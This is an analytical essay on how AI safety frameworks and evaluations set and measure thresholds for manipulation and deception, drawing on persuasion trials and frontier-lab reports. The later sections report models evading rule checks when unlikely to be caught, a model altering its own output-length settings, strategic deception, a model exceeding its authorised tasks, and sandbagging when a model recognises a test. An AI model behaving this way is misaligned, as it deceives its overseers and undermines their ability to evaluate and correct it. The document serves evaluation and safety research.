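The AI Act places extra obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the code of practice describes one way to meet them. An introduction in *AI Act Documents* to the code's safety and security chapter gives OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus as examples of such models. The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" do or believe, through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual.

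This definition is broader than the companies' versions. It covers deception aimed at one important official, which OpenAI's description of influence operations and election interference does not mention. It also requires a change in either behaviour or beliefs, whereas Google's wording joins the two with "and".

The code also requires companies that sign it to set clear and measurable thresholds for every systemic risk they identify, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). OpenAI's section on manipulation has no tiers, so it does not obviously meet this requirement. But OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of a fuller framework, which may contain more.

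To help companies comply, METR (2025) published an example framework for an imaginary developer in August 2025. The framework shows how difficult it is to set a measurable threshold for manipulation. A model reaches the tier for cyberattacks if it can solve, half the time, problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. It reaches the tier for AI research if it can do the same with eight-hour machine learning projects, or if it more than doubles researchers' speed. METR left the tier for manipulation blank and wrote that developers should define a measurable one.

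METR suggested ten ways to evaluate loss of control but only two for manipulation. Both measure how persuasive a piece of writing is, although the code particularly emphasizes conversations that run over many turns. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) still listed manipulation among the four risks that a developer must always assess after it was revised that November.

Article 5 of the AI Act instead bans practices regardless of how capable the system is. Nobody may sell or use an AI system whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the provider did not intend these effects.

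Harm to a single person can be enough to violate Article 5, so a chatbot far below every capability threshold could violate it by frightening one user into taking dangerous pills. A model that could swing an election but never tried to would cross a threshold without violating Article 5.

In China, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory set "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that models should not cross. The original framework covered seven areas. The update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, covers five, with persuasion and manipulation as one area and strategic deception as another. The two kinds of line resemble Google's alert thresholds and critical levels. The main difference is that the laboratory evaluates a range of models, whereas a company's thresholds apply only to its own. Common lines allow comparisons between developers, but the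 laboratory cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

### Which thresholds name a quantity

The company and European texts contain few numbers, and most of those describe the harm rather than the model:

| Text | What it sets for manipulation or deception | Measurable quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | A level for manipulation and one for stealth | None |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Four levels of persuasion | Comparison with human content, testable at Low and Medium |
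| OpenAI, April 2025 | Research categories that include deception | For severe harm only: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | No tier for manipulation; three for loss of control | For severe harm only: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident |
| Anthropic's voluntary policy, July 2026 | No threshold for manipulation | None |
| EU code of practice | A duty to set thresholds | Left to each company |
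| AI Act, Article 5 | A ban on certain techniques | None; harm must be "significant" |

The dollar threshold in one of OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm is at least a hundred times higher than in the other. Manipulation is more likely to meet the lower threshold, but its limit to "one incident" still excludes a lot. A fraudster who took $1,000 each from a million people would cause $1 billion in losses, and a regulator would have to decide whether that counted as one incident.

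A threshold set as an amount of harm also gives an evaluator little to test. Before release, an evaluator can measure how far a model shifts opinions or how often it persuades people to make a payment, but none of these texts connects such measurements to the harm. Google is the closest to being able to do so, because it defines alert thresholds partly by evaluation results. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* reports that Google's tests for manipulation include studies with human participants.

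### A threshold, or rules and monitoring?

Supporters of usage rules can point out that much of the danger lies outside the model. The effect of a campaign depends heavily on how many people it reaches, which no test before release can measure, but monitoring can detect a customer running hundreds of fake accounts. Persuasion is also hard to separate from useful abilities, because models persuade largely by supplying relevant facts quickly, and removing that ability would make them worse at giving advice. A threshold based on persuasiveness alone might therefore stop the release of every good model.

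Usage rules can also prohibit conduct that is far less harmful than a catastrophe. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes an Anthropic rule against using its products to generate rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". No company would set such a low threshold in a policy that decides whether to release a model.

But monitoring works only on models that the company runs itself, not on stolen models or ones that anyone can download. It also starts after release, and a company that relies on it has not set in advance any point at which it must stop. Usage rules apply to customers, so they don't address a model that manipulates people without being told to.

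Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects to OpenAI's decision for another reason. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz describes the company's concerns about persuasion as "mundane and reversible" but does not expect the threat to stay that way. A model at the old Critical level might be able to convince other AI systems as well as people. Mowshowitz connects this to another change in the framework. OpenAI used to treat unknown dangers as a category of their own, but now plans to revise the framework once a danger becomes known, and by then a highly persuasive model might already be in use.

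This argument depends on persuasion going far beyond the human range, and the evidence for that is still thin. The practical case for a threshold is stronger, because a company that tests every new model for persuasion can see whether the ability is growing. OpenAI gave that up when it stopped testing before release, though it could have kept the tests without the threshold.

Whether a threshold or monitoring works better also depends on the target. For election campaigns, monitoring is probably more useful, because their effect depends so much on reach and they leave traces. For fraud, monitoring helps only while the fraudster uses a hosted model. For deception of a company's own staff, a threshold is clearly better, because a model that can fool its supervisors may also be able to fool the monitoring, and it can do so inside the company before release.

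### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has since held back a model partly because of deception, without a persuasion threshold in place. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that the company had decided not to go ahead with the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble keeping the model within its authorised tasks.

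The decision concerned GPT-6.1 Astra's propensity to deceive, so it is not evidence that the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI's published tiers for loss of control might not have stopped the release, because they describe a model's abilities, not how often it uses them.

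## Estimating how far a model is from a threshold

No company policy gives a figure for how persuasive or deceptive a dangerous model would be, so an evaluator who wants to know how close a model is has to work one out. The estimate has five steps:

1. Choose a scenario in which influence leads to severe harm.
2. Choose a proxy, a quantity that a test can measure and that should rise with the harm, and decide what value of it would be dangerous.
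3. Measure the proxy while trying hard to bring out the model's ability.
4. Project the result forward to the next test.
5. Set an alert threshold far enough below the danger level to allow for progress and mistakes.

### Choosing a scenario and a proxy

Suppose a company secretly uses its popular chatbot to change users' views of a policy. The obvious proxy for this scenario is the shift in opinion after one persuasive conversation, because many experiments measure it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared this proxy with the scenario itself. They built a chatbot, had people use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject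 came up naturally. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them ended the study with a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while a single conversation changed it by 21 points. An evaluator who used the conversation as a proxy for the covert campaign would have overestimated the campaign's effect about twentyfold, or tenfold on the study's more precise three-question scale.

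Part of the reason is that 40% of the targeted users never saw the chatbot mention the policy, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But this explains less than half of the gap. The covert campaign had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations on the three-question scale. If all of it came from the 60% who saw a mention, the average effect on them was 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057. That is still only about a sixth of the conversation's 0.36, so passing remarks evidently persuade much less than a conversation does.

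A single conversation is a better proxy for a scam, because a scam victim is already talking to the system. But a scam succeeds only if the victim acts. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a condition's effect on opinions hardly predicted its effect on signing, with correlations of 0.05 and 0.18. An evaluator interested in fraud should therefore measure an action, such as the share of participants who hand over part of a bonus.

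Evaluations would be cheaper if AI models played the human participants. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) tested this with messages about the environment and found that simulated participants overestimated the effects on real ones. An overestimate errs on the side of caution, but its size depended on how the researchers had constructed the simulated participants, so an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

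The danger level has to come from the scenario too. Take a campaign that holds persuasive conversations with voters, and suppose that a 1-point shift in average opinion would be severe. If the campaign can reach 10% of the population and half of each shift lasts until the vote, the dangerous effect per conversation is

1 / (0.10 × 0.5) = 20 percentage points

These inputs are only illustrative, and halving the reach would double the danger level to 40 points.

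### Bringing out the model's ability

The same model can look harmless or impressive depending on its instructions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four models either a plain instruction to persuade or the instruction to use facts and evidence that had worked best in the 2025 British experiments. This is how much each model changed the share of people who supported a policy:

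| Model | Plain instruction | Facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4pp | 11.0pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4pp | 20.3pp |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9pp | 13.6pp |
| Grok 4 | 10.4pp | 13.7pp |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with one instruction and the least persuasive with the other. An evaluator who relied on the best-known technique would have missed almost half of GPT-5's effect. The individual figures are imprecise, with standard errors of 2 to 5 points, but GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in an earlier experiment in the same paper, from 17.1 to 12.7 points, with much smaller standard errors. Evaluators therefore need to search for good instructions again with each new model.

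The gap grows when several techniques are used together. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the best combinations reached 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, so reporting only the average would have understated by 6.5 points what a determined propagandist could achieve.

Weak elicitation can also distort forecasts. Apollo Research forecast a score of 0.73 for January 2026 on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems on which 1 is the level of human experts. It based the forecast on results that METR had obtained with little elicitation. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score by the end of 2025 was 1.13, although that result covers only five of the seven problems. Models may also have improved faster than expected, so elicitation probably accounts for only part of the error.

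Google tries to test each model with the extra software and computing power that people are likely to use with it. It acknowledges that, for most dangers, others may put much more effort into bringing out a capability than Google puts into assessing it. The exception is AI research, where Google does not expect anyone to try significantly harder than it does. Manipulation is not an exception, because a fraud ring has more reason than Google to find out how well a model can defraud people.

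### Projecting from size

The simplest projection assumes that larger models are more persuasive. Across the models in the 2025 British experiments, the effect of a conversation rose by 1.59 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model:

predicted gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(new compute / old compute)

Ten times the compute adds 1.59 points, and a hundred times adds about 3.2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites around 1.8 points, which matches the estimate of 1.83 for models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way.

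But size is only one influence on persuasiveness. The researchers tested two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which outside estimates put at the same training compute. The main difference was the later training that OpenAI gave them. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive. To gain as much from size alone, a developer would need

10^(3.50 / 1.59) ≈ 160 times the compute

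Even this figure is uncertain. The plausible range for the slope is 1.07 to 2.13 points, which puts the answer anywhere between about 44 and 1,900 times. The same conversion shows how other changes in the 2025 experiments compare with size:

| Change | Gain | Compute needed for the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| The best conditions instead of the average | 6.5pp | 12,000 times |
| OpenAI's later training of GPT-4o | 3.50pp | 160 times |
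| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of one written message | 2.94pp | 71 times |
| A reward model that chooses the replies of open models | 2.32pp | 29 times |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29pp | 28 times |
| Information about the listener | 0.43pp | 1.9 times |

The relation between size and persuasion was also unreliable among the models that matter most for capability thresholds, those that AI companies had trained for release. For these models, the estimate was only 0.32 points per tenfold increase, with a plausible range from −1.18 to 1.85. Grok-3, for example, had an estimated twelve times the training compute of GPT-4o, so the formula predicts a lead of 1.7 points. In the experiments, it was 0.4 points more persuasive than the older GPT-4o and 2.7 points less persuasive than the newer one. Size may still help these models, but there were only a few, and the companies'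 training methods differ enough to hide the effect.

A projection can also fail because people start using models differently. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) studied single messages and found that the leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The paper suggested that making models larger might soon stop making them more persuasive. That may have been right about single messages, but in the 2025 experiments, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a message from it, and conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive.

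Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release, but reassesses a later version only if it has improved enough to undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. To judge improvement, Google considers factors such as the version's size and its scores on general tests, and may add lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. This process could miss an update like GPT-4o's, which made the model much more persuasive without making it larger. A short persuasion experiment on every major update would be a better safeguard.

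### Setting the alert threshold

An alert threshold has to allow for three things: the progress expected before the next test, the ability that elicitation missed, and measurement error. A simple rule is

alert threshold = danger level − (expected progress + missed ability + measurement error)

Here is the rule with illustrative numbers. The danger level comes from the voter campaign above, and the rest are plausible guesses based on the experiments:

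| Quantity | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Danger level | 20.0pp | The voter campaign |
| Progress from size | 1.6pp | Ten times the compute before the next test |
| Progress from training methods | 3.5pp | Another improvement like GPT-4o's |
| Missed ability | 2.3pp | A propagandist adds a reward model |
| Measurement error | 1.5pp | Typical of the contest with the debaters |
| **Alert threshold** | **11.1pp** | 20.0 − 8.9 |

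A model that scored 13 points would set off the alert, although it seems to be 7 points below the dangerous level. Its real ability could already be 13 + 2.3 + 1.5 = 16.8 points, and 5.1 points of progress would then take its successor to 21.9. An evaluator who allowed only for size and measurement error would set the alert at 16.9 points, and the same model would not set it off.

The 20-point level depends entirely on invented figures for reach and duration, so the example does not show that current models are close to danger. It still shows which uncertainties deserve attention. Quadrupling the number of participants would halve the measurement error but raise the alert threshold by less than a point. Testing twice as often would raise it by about 2.5 points if progress were steady, but training methods improve in jumps, so the real benefit would be less predictable.

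The rule adds up several unfavourable possibilities that may not all occur together. This may be too cautious for measurement error, which is as likely to make a model look too persuasive as not persuasive enough. But progress and missed ability both make the estimate of a model's ability too low, so an evaluator has no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Estimates of how much time remains are even less certain. In the example, the model is 7 points below the danger level. If size were the only source of progress, gaining those points would take about 25,000 times the compute, or more than six years if compute grew tenfold every 18 months (another illustrative figure). Two more improvements like GPT-4o's, each taking eight months, would close the gap in 16 months. Neither projection includes a limit on how far people can be persuaded, though Hackenburg and colleagues consider one possible.

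Models that anyone can download need a larger safety margin because their developer cannot withdraw them, as it could a hosted model, if someone finds a better way to elicit their capabilities. The margin therefore has to cover elicitation techniques that nobody has invented yet. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that open models are only four to eight months behind closed ones, so a capability measured in a closed model may soon appear in a model that cannot be withdrawn.

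How a developer responds to an alert matters as much as where it sets the alert threshold. Google responds by assessing how close the model is to the critical level. If the model is far from that level and its risks are acceptable, Google may change the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the threshold was badly placed, but a company that raises the threshold whenever a model crosses it no longer has a warning. Such changes would be easier to judge if the developer wrote down the danger level and the reasons for each allowance before the test.

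### Comparison with human experts

We can compare a model with skilled people instead of setting a danger level in percentage points. This assumes that we know roughly how much harm such people can do, and that an equally skilled model could do at least as much.

The main difficulty is that the gap between models and people varies. In the contest with the debaters, the AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points depending on the issue. Five to ten months later, the lead averaged 1.5 points.

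Older studies differed on whether models or people were more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between the two, but results varied widely between studies. It covered older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and combined results from conversations and single messages. The contest with the debaters is much better evidence about current models in text conversations about policy.

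Human comparisons become less useful as models improve. Once a model outperforms everyone available for comparison, evaluators know it is above the human range, but they have no human reference point for how much more capable it would have to be to cause severe harm. Human comparisons also work better for persuasion than for a model deceiving its own supervisors, because nobody has a record of how often skilled people deceive the overseers of an AI system.

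### Prediction from component scores

An evaluator could instead test separate abilities and calculate what a model could do by combining them. This assumes that the evaluator has identified the right abilities and knows how they combine.

For opinions, the number of factual claims looks like a promising component to measure. In the contest with the debaters, the average number per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of conversations. If that held generally, an evaluator could estimate persuasiveness by counting claims in transcripts, without recruiting listeners.

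The link between how many claims a model makes and how persuasive it is probably doesn't hold generally. Chen, Kalla and Le had a model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of sources, evidence and numbers, and found no clear association between the ratings and how much people changed their views. Suggestions of concrete action, such as calling a representative, had the strongest association. These results come from individual conversations rather than group averages, and a persuader may suggest action because the listener already seems receptive. Still, they are a reason not to rely on a count of claims when assessing a model that persuades in some other way.

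A component can also predict one outcome but not another. In the first petition experiment, the amount people said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the effect on their support for the petition, but at −0.15 with the effect on signing it.

The method is even weaker for long deceptions. In the ten-step calculation, if an evaluator measures a 90% success rate for each step, give or take 3 percentage points, the chance of completing all ten could be anywhere from 25% to 48%. The agent may also find a route the evaluator did not think of. Component scores are more useful for showing which abilities are improving than for predicting when the whole deception will work.

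### Skill ratings from games

Games are an easy way to rate models, and a rating can track improvement over many models. Using a rating to estimate a model's distance from a threshold assumes that deceptive skill is a single quantity and that the opponents in the game resemble the people a dangerous model would have to deceive.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) gives reason to doubt both assumptions, although its tasks were not games. It measured how much Claude Opus 4.6 could raise another model's chance of approving something by deceiving that model. In one setting, the increase was 11 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, 61 with GPT-5.4 Mini and 79 with Gemma 4 31B. In a second setting, Sonnet was easier to deceive than GPT-5.4 Mini, with increases of 47 and 27 points respectively. An evaluator could therefore rate the same model a weak deceiver or a very strong one, depending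 on the target.

Ratings are also only relative. If every model became equally better at both deceiving and detecting, the ratings would stay the same, even though people would face more capable deceivers. Including the same human players, or the same older models, in every round would give the scale a fixed point. An evaluator would still need evidence from outside the games to determine what rating corresponds to severe harm.

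### Expert forecasts

Forecasters can account for things that a formula leaves out, such as new training methods. Relying on them assumes that they understand how AI influences people and that someone will eventually be able to check their forecasts.

Experts can be wrong even about the direction of an effect. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a survey in which 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields predicted whether conversations with a chatbot that tended to agree with its users would make people's decisions diverge more. Most (82.3%) expected more divergence, but the conversations reduced it by 0.134 standard deviations.

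Expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts about it. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. On the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, specialists were about as accurate as forecasters with strong track records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

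Respondents to a survey that closed in January 2025 estimated the probability that OpenAI would report by the end of the year that a model had scored High or above on persuasion before safeguards (*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*). The median was 40%. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April, so nobody could say whether the forecast was right.

The same survey's other questions about OpenAI's risk levels did get answers:

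| Risk | Increase in level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Medium to High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | No answer |

A common way to score forecasts is to average the squared errors, so that 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The three answered questions give

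(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

This is no better than always saying 50%, though three questions are far too few to judge skill. The respondents did better at predicting test scores. Their median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, against a result of 1.13, and for a set of very hard mathematics problems it was 40%, against 40.7%. But they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 points.

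The persuasion question was poor because forecasters had to predict what a company would report, which depends on the company's policy as well as its models. A question about the result of a specified experiment would be more informative, and OpenAI could not have cancelled it by rewriting its framework. For example, forecasters could predict how far the best model available in a year will shift opinion on the ten issues from the contest with the debaters.

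## Designing evaluations to detect a threshold

Even a well-specified experiment can provide warning of a threshold only if it measures something close to the harm. Many tests of manipulation don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Gausen sorts tests of AI influence into five kinds by increasing complexity and cost, and notes that the two cheapest kinds are the most common.

| Kind of test | What evaluators observe | What they learn about a threshold |
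|---|---|---|
| Refusal benchmark | Whether the model agrees to a manipulative request | Whether its safeguards hold, not what it could do without them |
| Simulated user | What the model writes in a long conversation with another model | Whether manipulative tactics are becoming more common |
| Expert red-teaming | The worst behaviour that skilled attackers can bring out | That an ability exists, if they succeed |
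| Usage monitoring | What happens after release | Whether harm is already occurring |
| Randomised trial | How far people's beliefs or actions change | How large the effect is, for these people and these stakes |

Refusal benchmarks measure propensity. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* describes one that counts how often models try to persuade people of controversial, conspiratorial or plainly harmful views. In August 2025, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-4o and two Gemini models tried almost every time on controversial topics and conspiracy theories, and less often on plainly harmful ones. GPT and Claude models have since improved, while Gemini models have got worse. The improvement does not show that the newer GPT models would be less persuasive if someone got past their refusals.

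Tests with simulated users are cheap enough to run on every version of a model, but their results do not carry over to people. Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to manipulate both real participants and simulated ones. It used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies to people and 64.5% of its replies to simulated users. The researchers think the simulated users probably talked differently from the people. They could also give the model more aggressive instructions when no person would read the replies, which may explain part of the gap. If the rate with simulated users rises from one version to the next, that is a reason to run a trial with people, but it cannot replace the trial.

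Red-teaming is better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If an expert gets a model to talk a consenting colleague into revealing a password, the model has that ability, but a failed attempt could mean either that the model lacks it or that the expert needed more time. Red-teamers are therefore most useful before a trial, when they can search for the instructions that make the model most persuasive.

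Monitoring is the only one of the five methods that covers use with real stakes and at real scale. But it has no control group, so a company that finds a user repeating a chatbot's claims cannot tell what the user would have believed without the chatbot. Monitoring can still expose a bad test, such as one that gave a low score to a model later used in successful frauds.

Gausen's team considers randomised trials the gold standard because influence depends on who the user is, how long the conversation lasts and where it happens. Only a trial produces a number that evaluators can compare with a danger level.

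### Nine trials of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran such a trial with Gemini 3 Pro. It consisted of nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked for at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics ("explicit steering"). In the other half, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or make things up ("non-explicit steering").

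Everyone then gave a second opinion and faced a choice about money:

- **Public policy.** Participants could give part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group that shared their final view.
- **Finance.** They divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake an extra $1 bonus on their strategy.
- **Health.** They compared two supplements, one stronger and one gentler, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial pack.

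The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious. These are the results across the three countries:

| Outcome | Cards | Model with only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
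| Health: paid for a trial pack | 10% | 10% | 11% |

"Changed sides" includes only people who began on the side the model or the cards opposed. In finance, the model clearly influenced both people's beliefs and what they did with their money. In public policy, it changed beliefs and persuaded more people to sign a petition, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, it beat the cards only at changing people's minds, and only when it was instructed to manipulate.

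*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, concludes from the weak result in health that success in one subject does not predict success in another. That is probably right, but the comparison depends heavily on the cards. The researchers also counted how many people who began neutral or on the favoured side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. After talking to the manipulative model, 59% did so in health and 49% in finance. The cards alone achieved 58% in health and 17% in finance, so the model appears to add almost nothing in health and a lot in finance. The health cards imitated reviews by other users, while the finance cards imitated analysts' opinions. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that stronger cards may explain part of the difference. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable.

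An evaluator who wants to track how far successive models are from a threshold should use the same cards for each model, because switching to a better set could make a new model look safer.

The differences between countries are also hard to interpret. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and policy, they were more willing to act but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. However, these comparisons measure how often people in each country changed their minds or acted, not how much more effect the model had than the cards. They are a good reason to test in more than one country, but they don't show which country is most vulnerable to AI.

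### More manipulation, similar results

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate (explicit steering) and in 8.8% when it was not (non-explicit steering). But the share of people who changed sides was similar, at 49% under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, and the difference could be due to chance.

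People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded where it disparaged some group or cast doubt on their other sources of information. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

The finding that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy is well supported for public policy, the only subject in which the researchers counted tactics. It is less clear for other subjects. In health, instructions to manipulate raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%, so manipulation may well have helped.

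The count is also less reliable than it appears. The model that searched for tactics was correct on about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a harder set. In a small check, experts and laypeople agreed with each other no more than they would by chance. A threshold based on counting manipulative replies will be hard to defend if people cannot agree on which replies are manipulative.

### Google's verdicts

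Google DeepMind uses this method to decide whether a model has reached the company's level for harmful manipulation. For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 610 people in the UK either read cards or talked to a model that was told to persuade them and had the option of using manipulative tactics. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the cards on most measures. It used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not reliably more effective. The report concludes that the results "did not near alert thresholds".

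Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) also reports a result below the alert threshold. The largest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro.

Neither document gives a figure for the threshold, so an outsider cannot tell whether 3.6 is close to it. An odds ratio is also an awkward unit for a threshold. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who show it divided by the number who do not, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. An odds ratio of 3.6 could mean that the model raised the share of people who changed their minds from 5% to 16%, or from 50% to 78%, which would matter far more in most scenarios.

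The estimate may also be imprecise. In the Gemini 3 Pro study, 421 people talked to the model and 189 read the cards. If half of them counted towards a given measure of belief, roughly as in the nine studies, and 30% of the card readers changed their minds, an estimated odds ratio of 3.6 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 2.1 to 6. Two models that differ substantially could therefore get the same score.

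The alert threshold is meant to give warning before any new model can reach the critical level, but nobody outside the company can check that it does without knowing the threshold's value and the margin used to set it.

Like Google, xAI tests for manipulation. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

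### Why trials use mild stand-ins

British participants in the finance study stood to lose at most 50p, and that loss was not real, because, as Akbulut and colleagues explain, nobody can justify causing real harm in an experiment. Afterwards, participants had to watch a video that explained the deception and answer questions about it.

Low stakes in an experiment could make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is. Someone who bets £1 on a chatbot's advice might refuse to bet their savings. But a fraudster can spend months on a lonely or frightened person, use private information and make threats, none of which an ethics committee would allow. There is no general way to tell which error is larger.

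Evaluators could vary the amount of money at stake. If 60% of people followed the model's advice with £1 at risk, 45% with £10 and 30% with £100, the trend would suggest about 15% at £1,000. Extending a straight line that far is not very reliable, but it is better than assuming that the £1 result applies at every stake.

Evaluators could also have the model push people in a harmless direction. Trials in which AI argued against conspiracy theories or raised money for charity measured large effects without hurting anyone. The drawback is that a model arguing for something true and worthwhile can offer good evidence, which a fraudster's model would lack.

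Participants in a trial are rarely as unguarded as real victims, and advance consent would help with this. Employers already send their staff fake phishing emails. Similarly, volunteers could agree that someone may try to trick them out of a small sum at some point in the next few months, and that they will get the money back.

King says that Google is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be more susceptible. The nine studies covered only text, and the company also plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents.

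### Few benchmarks for deceiving overseers

Trials with the public provide little evidence about whether a model could deceive the people who supervise it, and few benchmarks test for this. Of the 50 deception benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed, 38 concern deception of users, eight deception of evaluators, and three deception of developers or the training process.

The benchmarks concentrate on false statements more than on omissions and misleading truths, and 29 of them study deception that arises as a side effect of training rather than strategic deception. The largest group by subject, 21 benchmarks, tests claims about the outside world. Few test whether a model describes its own abilities accurately, although a model that understates them to an evaluator hides how close it is to a threshold.

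Shi and colleagues recommend varying whether a lie would serve the model's interests and separately checking that the model can give the accurate answer. Without that check, evaluators may mistake ignorance for lying.

Some of Google DeepMind's tests examine whether a model can get around its overseers. In one, the model works in customer support and has to resolve as many requests as possible while following certain rules. Breaking the rules saves time, but another system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get the best score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and break the rules when it is unlikely to be caught.

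Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven on situational awareness. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well on stealth but much better on situational awareness. It succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. One of these requires a model to detect that its settings limit the length of its answers, and to change those settings. Google DeepMind judged it to be below the alert threshold because its results on the other challenges were inconsistent.

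Outside evaluators found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. That argument works only if the model's low scores on tests of these skills reflect what it can do.

### When the model recognises the test

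A low score can mean either that a model lacks the capability being tested or that it is hiding that capability. A model able to deceive strategically may realise that a high score will lead its developers to restrict or retrain it. If it also has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise when it is probably being tested, it can behave well during the test or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

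The effect on the evidence is easy to calculate. Let q be the chance, before the test, that the model has the dangerous ability. Let d be the chance that the test reveals the ability in a model that tries its best, and h the chance that a capable model hides it. If the test never gives a false alarm, then after a low score the chance that the model is capable is

q[1 − d(1 − h)] / (q[1 − d(1 − h)] + 1 − q)

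With q at 10% and d at 90%, the results are:

| Chance that a capable model hides its ability | Chance that the model is capable, after a low score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 10% |

If a capable model always hides its ability, the evaluator learns nothing from a low score. A high score is informative however often capable models hide their ability, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks.

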